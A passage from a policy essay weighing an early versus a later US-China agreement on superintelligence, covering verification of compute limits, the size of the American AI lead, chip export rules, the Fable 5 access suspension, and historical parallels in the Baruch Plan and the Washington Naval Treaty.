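Equal limits would take more from the United States, because it is ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its draft treaty would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It recommends signing anyway because racing would be riskier. An American president who expected to win safely would have little reason to agree, and neither would a Chinese government that was unconcerned about the risks. An early agreement therefore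 requires leaders in both countries to be worried, whereas the later deal requires only that the Chinese government know it has lost and trust the United States.

### Why breakout is tempting

Aschenbrenner objects that an early ban on superintelligence would be as fragile as a ban on nuclear warheads. In a note to *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he adds that rapid technological change makes disarmament unstable, because a country that cheats, or never signed, can quickly overtake the rest. He cites the arms limits after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, as agreements that made a changing military balance less stable. An agreement on AI would have the same problem if a few months' lead were decisive.

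An agreement could make breakout less tempting by leaving both countries with powerful AI and limiting only the automated research that might turn a small lead into a huge one. A country that cheated would then face a rival with strong systems of its own. But if one side secretly restarted automated research, a lead of months might very quickly matter again.

Inspectors would not have to discover a secret programme immediately if they could keep it small. Suppose a six-month lead is decisive, cheating goes unnoticed for a year, and the honest country makes no progress in that time. A country that cheated with all its chips would gain 12 months and win. But if inspectors could account for most of its chips, and the hidden remainder let it advance at a third of the normal speed, it would gain only four months.

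Better methods would weaken this protection over time. IFP says developers may be getting at least ten times more out of the same training compute every year. At that rate, in two years a hidden cluster one-hundredth the size of today's largest could train a model as good as today's best. An agreement that slowed AI research would slow these improvements too, but inspectors would still have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

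### What inspectors could and could not detect

Large data centres are hard to hide. IFP would have American intelligence agencies look for them with satellite images, infrared sensors, spies and records of the chip supply chain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' documents as well, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides its chips. Inspectors could also check a building's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, and use cameras to see whether anyone removed chips or tampered with their equipment. These methods would probably reveal a secret complex as big as the largest American ones, but a few thousand smuggled chips in an ordinary warehouse would be much harder to find.

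Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, since the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. IFP describes four approaches:

- Meters attached to a data centre record signals such as its power use, from which inspectors infer what kind of work is running.
- Secure mechanisms inside the chips help confirm claims about how their owner uses them.
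- Spot checks automatically re-run a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the owner declared.
- A trusted AI system examines sensitive records, reports only whether there was a breach and then wipes its memory.

Spot checks would work better against large training runs than against small experiments. If the work is divided into equal pieces and inspectors re-run a random 1% of them, they have about a 95% chance of catching a forbidden run of 300 pieces, but about a 10% chance of catching an experiment of 10 pieces. Spot checks would not catch any work done in data centres that inspectors don't know about.

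Distributed training, in which developers combine many small clusters for a single run, is another problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes exempting data centres with too few chips, or the wrong kind, for a large run. That saves inspectors a lot of work, but it creates a loophole that grows as distributed training improves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers and records of changes in chip ownership could still expose developers who use the loophole.

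Tracking computing power would not show whether a country had stolen or discovered better algorithms. Aschenbrenner thinks a person could explain the crucial ones in a one-hour call. Inspectors could limit how many chips a country had to run them, but would find it hard to know how much those chips could now achieve.

IFP says that none of these technologies is mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. It wants a consortium of government and industry to build a data centre that outsiders can verify, and to hold a contest between teams with their own small clusters. The teams would sign mock agreements, then win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. Nobody knows yet how easily a determined government could fool the inspectors, and such a contest would show this.

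For now, a crude agreement would be easier to verify than a precise one. IFP expects that a reliable deal today would require large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down. Inspectors can tell that a data centre has no power, but they cannot yet tell with confidence that a running one is staying below a limit on automated research. This is a problem for supporters of pacing, who want to limit dangerous research without interrupting everything else, and for Aschenbrenner, whose later deal would need the same verification tools to stop China from cheating.

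### Whether talks would only buy China time

Some Americans fear that China would keep talking while its labs caught up. This is a serious objection to pausing during the talks, since an eight-month pause would use up an eight-month lead, but a weak objection to talks alone. Brundage and Werner want vigorous competition to continue, and the Center's proposals don't require the United States to give up any chips.

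Delay helps whichever side is gaining, and the advocates of early talks disagree about which side that is. Brundage and Werner think the gap has closed substantially, and that a frightened Beijing could build an enormous data centre, of 5 or 10 gigawatts, much faster than the United States could. If they are right, the terms available to Washington will get worse. IFP thinks the United States could widen its lead, in which case waiting would improve the American position and give China a reason to settle early. An agreement might be easiest while neither government is sure that it would gain from waiting.

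China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in a student essay contest, gives another reason to reach an agreement soon. It estimates that about two dozen organisations in the two countries do all the frontier work, so the governments could still enforce a common rule. Its warning that this might not be possible in five years is a guess. But if training gets cheaper, more organisations could build dangerous systems, and inspectors would have more places to watch.

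Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September 2026, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress says Chinese cooperation could in principle change his mind, though it admits he might refuse anyway.

### Whether racing first would spoil a later deal

A race might lead Beijing to expect containment whatever it does. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing believe, China would be rational to see an American project as a threat to its existence. Brundage and Werner warn that Beijing might respond by neglecting safety, invading Taiwan sooner or concentrating its AI industry in one national champion. They would therefore give the Chinese Communist Party an immediate assurance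 that the United States doesn't intend to use AI to destabilise it. Aschenbrenner would give much the same assurance, but only after China had lost the race.

The record of export controls only partly supports this view. China Focus says that the Biden administration's controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that China must not depend on another power. But it dates the Party's goal of self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing to 2020, before Biden took office. The controls seem to have reinforced a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

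There is even less evidence that harsh language does lasting damage. Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He acknowledges that the study didn't cover political leaders. If the finding holds for AI, it may be better evidence of whether American voters would accept a deal than of whether Beijing would.

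On the other side, Noahpinion expects a comfortable American lead to make China more cooperative, and Goldstein and Salib propose threatening China's access to computing power to get a mutual slowdown. The two governments agreed to an official AI dialogue in 2026, after years of chip controls, so the pressure didn't make talks impossible, though it may not have caused them. The Center for American Progress partly credits the shock that summer when American companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

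China Focus draws on William Norris, a specialist in economic statecraft, for a rule that could reconcile some of this evidence. The rule is that economic pressure will not make a state give up an interest it considers existential, so the demand has to be small enough for the target to accept. The size of the US demand would then matter more than the amount of pressure. Chip controls, for example, might help to win equal limits on the most dangerous research but fail to win a permanent Chinese exit from frontier AI.

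Washington can apply pressure and make an early offer at the same time, as long as it says which restrictions it would lift or not impose if China agreed. Racing first postpones the offer until the United States has won, and until then Beijing sees only the pressure. If Washington offered a deal on equal terms now and Beijing refused, the United States could still race, and it would have lost little if it had kept working during the talks. The United States would find it much harder to race for several years and then convince Beijing that containment had never been the aim.

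## Whether China would believe in the American lead and the promised benefits

To sign the later deal, the Chinese government would have to believe that it could no longer catch up and that the United States would deliver the promised benefits. Whether it believed that it could no longer catch up would depend on how large the American lead was and whether Beijing could see it. Beijing would probably judge the promises by how Washington had handled existing sales of American chips and AI models.

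### The measured lead

Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years, and in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead. Estimates made in 2026 mostly put the lead at four to nine months, though they measure different things.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. This does not directly measure the gap between China and the United States, although it is sometimes read that way because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese. American companies release open models too, and Chinese labs keep some of theirs closed. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared the two countries' models on cyber skills alone and put two Chinese models four to seven months behind.

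Broader comparisons give a slightly larger gap. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk cites an average lag of seven months, from Epoch. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, Tom's Hardware mentions a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and expects it to grow to as much as nine months.

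Epoch dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk thinks this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It would add about two months to the lead. Beijing cannot easily check that part of the lead without spies.

### From seven months to two years

The difference between a seven-month lead and a two-year lead is larger than it sounds. The table shows how many times longer the tasks the leader's AI could complete would be for a given lead, if task length doubles every four months or every seven. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person.

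| American lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

If the best Chinese model could do one day's work on its own, an American model four to seven months ahead could do two to three and a half days' work. An American model 24 months ahead could do 64 days' work, or about three months of a person's job. The shorter lead is useful, but China could still do much the same work in smaller pieces. A 24-month lead might let the United States automate whole projects that China would still have to staff with people.

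Supporters of the two-step plan can reply that a lead of a few months will matter more once AI speeds up AI research. If the doubling time fell to one month, a seven-month lead would mean a 128-fold gap. That is possible, and it is why Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be decisive. But a lead that grew this way would become decisive very suddenly, leaving Beijing little time to notice it, let alone negotiate.

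Without such a speed-up, the United States would need a much bigger advantage in computing power. According to the IFP estimate that ChinaTalk cites, the current advantage of about 16 to 1 should give the United States a 13-month lead, but distillation cuts that by about half. Even if China stopped distilling American models, the lead would only just reach the low end of Anthropic's range.

If the lead grows by the same number of months each time the computing advantage doubles, a 24-month lead would require a computing advantage of about 170 to 1. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the 2% ratio held across all the chips in both countries, the American advantage would be 50 to 1 and the lead about 18 months. China would not fall that far behind at once, because it still has the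 Nvidia chips it bought or smuggled, but the comparison also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make for American labs. Anthropic's scenario is therefore conceivable, but the United States would have to keep its restrictions tight for years to reach it.

### Why Beijing might not think it had lost

Chinese leaders could accept every estimate above and still expect to catch up, because China has so far stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips. After Anthropic built Claude Mythos, 80,000 Hours reported that China was expected to have an equally good model within months. Chinese leaders would need some reason to think the next breakthrough would take longer to match.

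Chinese readers also see smaller numbers. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Yet in late November, according to Tom's Hardware, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 28% below the best American model's 65. The index's methods had recently changed, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new tests.

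Percentages like these depend on the test. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 97% of the time and another 94%. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first model finishes about 22% of jobs and the second about 5%. A Chinese official could honestly say the models are three percentage points apart, while an American official could honestly say the first is almost five times as likely to finish a job.

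Chinese researchers also dispute the size of the American lead in AI investment. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) describes a report by a team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. Measured by the capital spending of big technology companies, China will invest about one-eighth as much as the United States in 2026. The team counted all domestic AI spending instead and put China's total at $220 billion, about a quarter of the American total of $840 billion. They conceded that AI is adding nearly 1.3 percentage points to American economic growth and less than 0.4 points to China's.

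Beijing may also judge the race by different measures and think it is winning. GZERO Media puts the United States ahead in capital and computing power, but China ahead in open models, power generation, popular support for AI and the use of AI in industry and government. If China's leaders cared most about those last four areas, they would be slow to conclude that they had lost.

Chinese leaders probably know more about their country's position in AI than their newspapers print. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese labs worry about falling further behind for lack of chips, and that the people in China who call export controls futile are mostly officials and state media. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in saying this. Even if it is right, Chinese leaders who privately believed in the American lead would find it hard to act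 on that belief. The Korea Times reports that People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, called in October for more public confidence in China's AI after people claimed online that the country was failing to use it productively. Leaders who had spent years telling the public that China was catching up would have to explain why they were giving up on building frontier AI.

American officials also give Beijing reason to doubt the lead. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Anyone in Washington who wants faster development or tighter chip controls has a reason to describe the lead as fragile. The more often they describe it that way, the less a Chinese negotiator will believe a later president who says the race is over.

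None of these tests measures whether one country could disarm another, which is what makes a lead militarily decisive. The two governments might therefore agree about every benchmark and still disagree about whether one could disarm the other.

### How American chip policy has moved the gap

Washington loosened its chip policy at the end of 2025 and tightened it less than a year later. In December 2025, Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chip to China, with a 25% fee for the US government. A rule published in January 2026 then moved such sales from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Between December and May, the administration approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips out of 3.4 million requested, according to licensing figures that a House committee released in November (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*).

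The approvals probably did little to narrow the gap, because few chips arrived. By May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. Chinese labs were getting much of their computing power in other ways. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was legal because export law covered selling chips but not renting them.

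The Commerce Department closed much of this loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre abroad that provides a company headquartered in China with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre cannot avoid the rule by renting through a middleman, and chips already installed can come under it if their use changes.

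The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that the four Southeast Asian countries had been among the world's biggest importers of AI chips relative to their economies. A third part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan.

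McGuire considers the rule real progress but sees a large gap in it. The rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could rent in Virginia instead of Malaysia. He also expects smugglers to move to countries the rule doesn't list.

Some early evidence of an effect had emerged by the start of December. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5 and that the rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. It has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

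Much of this is still a forecast. GLM-5.5 was due in the same month that the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly have caused the first delay. One of the sources partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centre operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to keep serving Chinese customers, and that Washington will judge each request separately. The size of the effect will depend on how many requests it grants.

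Slower releases would widen the measured gap. If a lab's models are four months behind when they come out and it releases one every six months, the lab is seven months behind on average, because it falls further behind until its next release. If it releases one a year, the average rises to ten months. The national gap would grow by less than three months, since other Chinese labs would release models in between.

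The safeguards against distillation may matter as much as the chips. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But the company expects distillers to find ways around its defences, and a grey market in China resells access to its models. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta instead. Developers can still train their own models on the sequence of actions a coding model takes on their machines, which they can see even when its reasoning is hidden.

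The restrictions could widen the American lead but make Beijing less likely to believe it will last. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects Chinese models to fall further behind in the near term, while the move to domestic chips makes the industry harder to cut off later. Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If Beijing thinks its labs are behind because of a temporary shortage, it will wait for the shortage to end rather than make a deal.

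Beijing could also hope that Washington will change its mind again. Julian Gewirtz, another former Biden official, told ChinaTalk that Trump seemed largely unaware of the rule when he spoke about China policy on the day it came out. WSB Radio's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Trump soon afterwards pressed Nvidia to take back its chief executive, who had resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy and had long argued for selling chips to China. This gives Beijing a reason to hold out, though it doesn't show that Trump will loosen the rule.

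### The chips that China was allowed to buy

The H200 episode is a partial test of whether China accepts benefits that would make it depend on the United States. Chinese companies were eager to buy the chips, but their government held them back. The companies ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)*.

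In January 2026 the Chinese authorities told customs agents that Nvidia's H200 chips were not permitted, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*. The authorities gave no reason and did not say whether the ban was permanent. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) says some companies were told to buy H200s only when "necessary", such as for university research labs. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, published by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says Beijing let a few important developers buy the chips but limited imports.

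The obvious explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect its own chip industry. The Decoder (2026) reported that officials were considering a quota requiring H200 buyers to also buy a certain share of Chinese chips. This would give Huawei and its competitors customers while still letting the labs get some of the H200s they needed.

Beijing may also have been worried about security. Under the plan that The Decoder described, the military, government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure could not buy H200s at all. MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026) reports that China banned a range of foreign cybersecurity software at about the same time. China didn't need to ban security software to help its chipmakers, so broader distrust of foreign technology was probably part of the reason for the H200 curbs.

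Two other explanations would make the episode less informative. Chinese labs could rent newer chips abroad, so China gave up less than it seems by turning down the H200. Beijing might also have been bargaining, since a vague ban is easy to lift in return for better chips or a lower price, though there is no direct evidence of this. The American conditions were also strict and the volumes limited, so Beijing was not responsible for all of the missing deliveries.

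The episode's implications for the later deal depend on Beijing's motive. If Beijing was protecting its chipmakers so that it could compete at the frontier, it would have less reason to protect them after giving up the frontier. If it distrusted American technology, it would distrust the later deal even more. If it was bargaining, a better offer might work. The November rule left China with fewer alternatives to buying chips, so its response to this chip could have been a better test, but Nvidia has stopped offering it.

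The H200 was also one of the safer benefits that China could accept, because the United States cannot easily take back a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre. The United States could at any time cut off online access to an American AI system, or the supply of goods that cannot be made without one. If Beijing hesitated over chips because it feared dependence, it would have more reason to hesitate over such access or goods.

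### How quickly access can end

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw access to an American AI model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model available, on a Tuesday, and it was offline by Friday. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access, apparently because someone had found a way around the model's safeguards.

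In practice no foreigner could use the model, even inside the United States, and the order may have covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign, so it shut the model down for everyone. McGuire complained that Canadians could not use the model while loopholes let the chips used to build such models go to China.

The Fable order is more relevant to the later deal because it was not aimed at China. Beijing might expect to lose its benefits if it cheated, but the order suggests that it could also lose them while keeping every promise, because of a safety problem it had nothing to do with. Such problems might come up more often as AI becomes more powerful, and an American president would have good reasons to act on them quickly.

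Still, the episode is only limited evidence, because no treaty promised anyone access to Fable 5, nobody had come to rely on a model that was a few days old, and the suspension lasted only weeks. An agreement could require notice before a suspension, or a replacement of similar value. But it would be harder to stop Washington from claiming a safety emergency when its real reason was political, and if the evidence was secret, China could not easily tell whether the emergency was real.

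### Whether Washington would make the offer

All of this assumes that the United States would make an offer. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" gives a winner no obvious reason to share. Aschenbrenner's reason for sharing is American safety, which might persuade a president who feared an attack, but perhaps not one who thought he had already won.

Trump allowed the H200, an advanced chip, to be sold to China in return for a fee, which suggests that he might at least sell China some of the benefits. But selling a chip is different from promising a share of the benefits for decades, and even the chip sale was unpopular. The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures, and McGuire called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. In January 2026 the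 House had voted 369 to 22 to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, although the Senate had not passed the bill by May. A president who offered China a share in superintelligence would face the same critics, with far more at stake.

The timing also makes the promised benefits harder to believe, because a new president takes office in January 2029. If the lead became clear in 2028, as in Anthropic's good scenario, Trump would have at most a year to negotiate, and his successor would have to deliver nearly everything he had promised. GZERO Media expects the argument over chips to continue into the 2028 election, so the candidates may already have committed to a harder line.

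Recent US policy on exporting AI models gives Beijing little reason to expect continuity. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI exports included controls on the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration did not enforce. The Trump administration then restricted Fable 5 by letter in June 2026, and in November formally cancelled the Biden rule, including the controls on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Each step may have made sense at the time, but together they would worry anyone planning to depend on American AI for twenty years.

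An example with invented numbers shows how such changes add up. Suppose the deal would bring China benefits worth 40, spread evenly over five presidential terms. The president who signs it keeps his word, and at each later change of term there is an 80% chance that the deal survives. The deal then has a 41% chance of lasting through all five terms, and its expected benefits to Beijing fall to about 27. That is a loss of about a third, even with a fairly optimistic guess about American politics, and it leaves out the possibility that a much stronger United States would go on to coerce China.

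### Guarantees in law and in hardware

Supporters of the deal can reply that it need not depend on anyone's good faith. The United States could build its promises into institutions that a later president could not easily undo, or into hardware that the president could not switch off.

A treaty would be harder to abandon than a president's promise, but presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties before. Congress could also pass a law, which only another law could repeal. That law would have to limit the Commerce Department's emergency powers, because the department stopped access to Fable 5 with a letter, and The National Law Review notes that the November rule lets it impose licence requirements on chips in a similar way. Congress seems unlikely to pass a law that lets the department do this to everyone except China. A more realistic law might allow a short suspension and require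 the approval of a joint US-Chinese body to extend it.

Such a body would also have to deal with cheating. The United States would want to be able to cut off China's benefits if China broke the deal, and China would want to be sure that the United States could not cut them off for any other reason. Someone both governments trusted would have to decide whether China had broken the deal. Even then, if the body ruled against the United States, it could not force a militarily dominant country to obey.

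Handing over the benefits early would partly solve this problem. In the example above, if China received half the benefits in the first term and the rest evenly over the other four, the expected value of the benefits would rise from 27 to about 32. Some benefits would also be permanent, since a country that has learned how to make a drug can keep making it whatever the United States does. But handing over more at the start would leave the United States with less to withhold if China cheats later.

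The hardware version would put chips and a powerful model in China, where a US government order could not cut off access to them. Chinese engineers could then run the model without permission, but they might also use the chips for a breakout. The United States would therefore want chips with built-in controls that enforced the agreed limits, for example by blocking their use in large training runs. The United States would have to be sure that China could not remove these controls, and China would have to be sure that they didn't include a hidden off switch.

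China's government would be hard to persuade of this, since it kept H200s out of its state bodies on security grounds. Inspectors from both countries could examine the design and test random samples from the factory, which might catch crude tampering. Nobody has shown that this would catch subtle tampering in a chip with billions of parts. China could make the chips itself under American inspection, but it would then keep an advanced chip industry, which is much of what it would need for a breakout.

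A model stored in China would also become outdated if the United States kept building. After two years at the pace in the earlier example, American systems could handle tasks 64 times as long as the stored model could. China would have to rely on Washington for updates or fall steadily further behind, even if the guarantee still worked perfectly. An American pause would preserve the value of what China had received, but the 2024 plans don't include a commitment to pause.

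Hardware could not guarantee the promise that may matter most to Beijing, that the United States would leave the Chinese government alone. A chip can limit what its owner computes, but it cannot stop a stronger country from using sanctions, spies or weapons. To protect itself, China would need something the United States could not take away, such as a nuclear force that would survive an attack or control over supplies that Americans need. Washington would have to deliberately leave China some of that power, even though it had raced to gain the upper hand.

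## How trailing powers answered such offers in the past

Governments that were behind in an important weapon have faced similar offers before, mostly about nuclear weapons and once about battleships. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that one of these offers, help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation, is "the only path that's been shown to work". Whether he is right depends on which governments accepted, what they gave up and whether they kept the agreement. How many of them feared the weapon itself also matters, because the two-step plan depends on China accepting even if it doesn't fear AI.

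### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented it on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. In one way this was more generous than Aschenbrenner's offer to China, because the United States would eventually have gone without the weapon too.

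The two sides disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. Baruch said in his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the controls and punishments were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every country renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, as the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) reported in a secret cable that evening. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Gromyko wanted to consider how to enforce the ban only after it had taken effect.

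Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have lost their bombs while the Soviet army stayed in Europe, without any check on whether Moscow was secretly building a bomb. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits at the start while the Americans kept making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked out early after learning a great deal and giving up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

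The later deal would have the same problem, because China would have to stop its frontier work and admit inspectors at the start, while the benefits from the United States would arrive over many years. An American report that Baruch used as his starting point had a partial remedy, which was to spread the authority's plants among several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

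A better order would probably not have won Stalin over. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he seems not to have feared the bomb's effects or an arms race, and that he expected to catch up or to compensate with other forces. In November 1946 he did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection, but under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

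According to the Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat privately told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped producing bombs. His conclusion should worry anyone who expects an American pause to persuade China to negotiate. But it was one man's impression, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda.

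The Commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Two of Washington's leading science officials had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was about right. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, judged the American lead less accurately than the Soviet Union did. He compared the two countries' industries to an oxcart and an automobile, and thought catching up would take much longer.

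This lead was never decisive, as a supporter of the two-step plan could point out. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, by Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, and the Soviet Union had a huge army. Still, a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world did not convince Moscow that it had lost. Washington also did not use the monopoly to force an agreement, although some Americans wanted it to. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its nuclear facilities bombed. Truman never tried anything like this, partly because the American public was tired of war.

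### Japan accepts a smaller fleet

Japan, by contrast, accepted an inferior position in writing. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 50% larger than the defender's. At 70%, Japan would have faced an American fleet 43% larger than its own, which it thought it could beat. At 60%, the American fleet would be 67% larger.

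Japan accepted mainly because a naval race would have been worse. The United States had a far bigger economy and could have built many more ships. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, moderate Japanese politicians feared what a race would do to their economy. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet too. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, built or under construction. Hughes could also hold out for limiting Japan to 60% of American tonnage, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions and he knew Japan would settle for that.

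The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Japan, in return for accepting fewer ships than its rivals, asked Britain and the United States to limit the defences of their bases in the western Pacific. Without strong bases in places such as Guam and the Philippines, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan at the start of a war. Hughes agreed partly because he thought Congress would never pay for the bases. The agreement left Japan with naval dominance in its own region.

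The limit on bases was a more dependable guarantee than anything Aschenbrenner proposes offering China. A fortified harbour takes years to build in plain view, so Japan would have known in time if the Americans were breaking their word. China would get much less warning of a broken promise not to interfere in its affairs. In 1922 the leader also cut its own forces and Japan kept a large modern navy, whereas under the proposal in the 2024 essays China would leave the AI frontier altogether.

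The treaty does support the two-step plan, though, as evidence that a weaker power may accept limits out of self-interest. Japan's leaders feared American battleships and the cost of their own, not battleships as such.

Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the beginning, and they grew angrier when a 1930 treaty signed in London extended the limits to smaller warships. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed that treaty through, and Hamaguchi died of the wound. In 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* connects Japan's withdrawal to its resentment about naval parity and its 1931 occupation of Manchuria, which other countries condemned. By the time Japan gave notice of its withdrawal in December 1934, very different people were running its policy.

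*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* contains the written instructions behind that notice. Tokyo wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or severely limit "aggressive war vessels". According to the Press Association's *Naval Treaty Denounced*, Saito said Japan would discard half of its navy if all three powers accepted the same maximum. An equal maximum would have suited Japan, which could keep its fleet in one ocean while the Americans and British had several to patrol. In a draft reply, the State Department contrasted equality of armament with equality of security, reasoning that equal fleets would not make every country equally safe.

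Japan's offer may have been propaganda. If it was sincere, Japan cared more about its rank than about the number of its ships, which fits Goldstein and Salib's view that China will not accept permanent second place. But Japan did accept second place for almost 15 years, until the limits expired at the end of 1936.

This history only partly supports Aschenbrenner's use of the treaty as a warning. Naval technology was changing, and the powers shifted some of their competition to ships the treaty didn't limit. But the treaty broke down because Japan openly withdrew, not because of a secret crash programme. Japan gave two years' notice, after its politics and its ambitions in China had changed.

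### Civilian reactors for a promise not to build bombs

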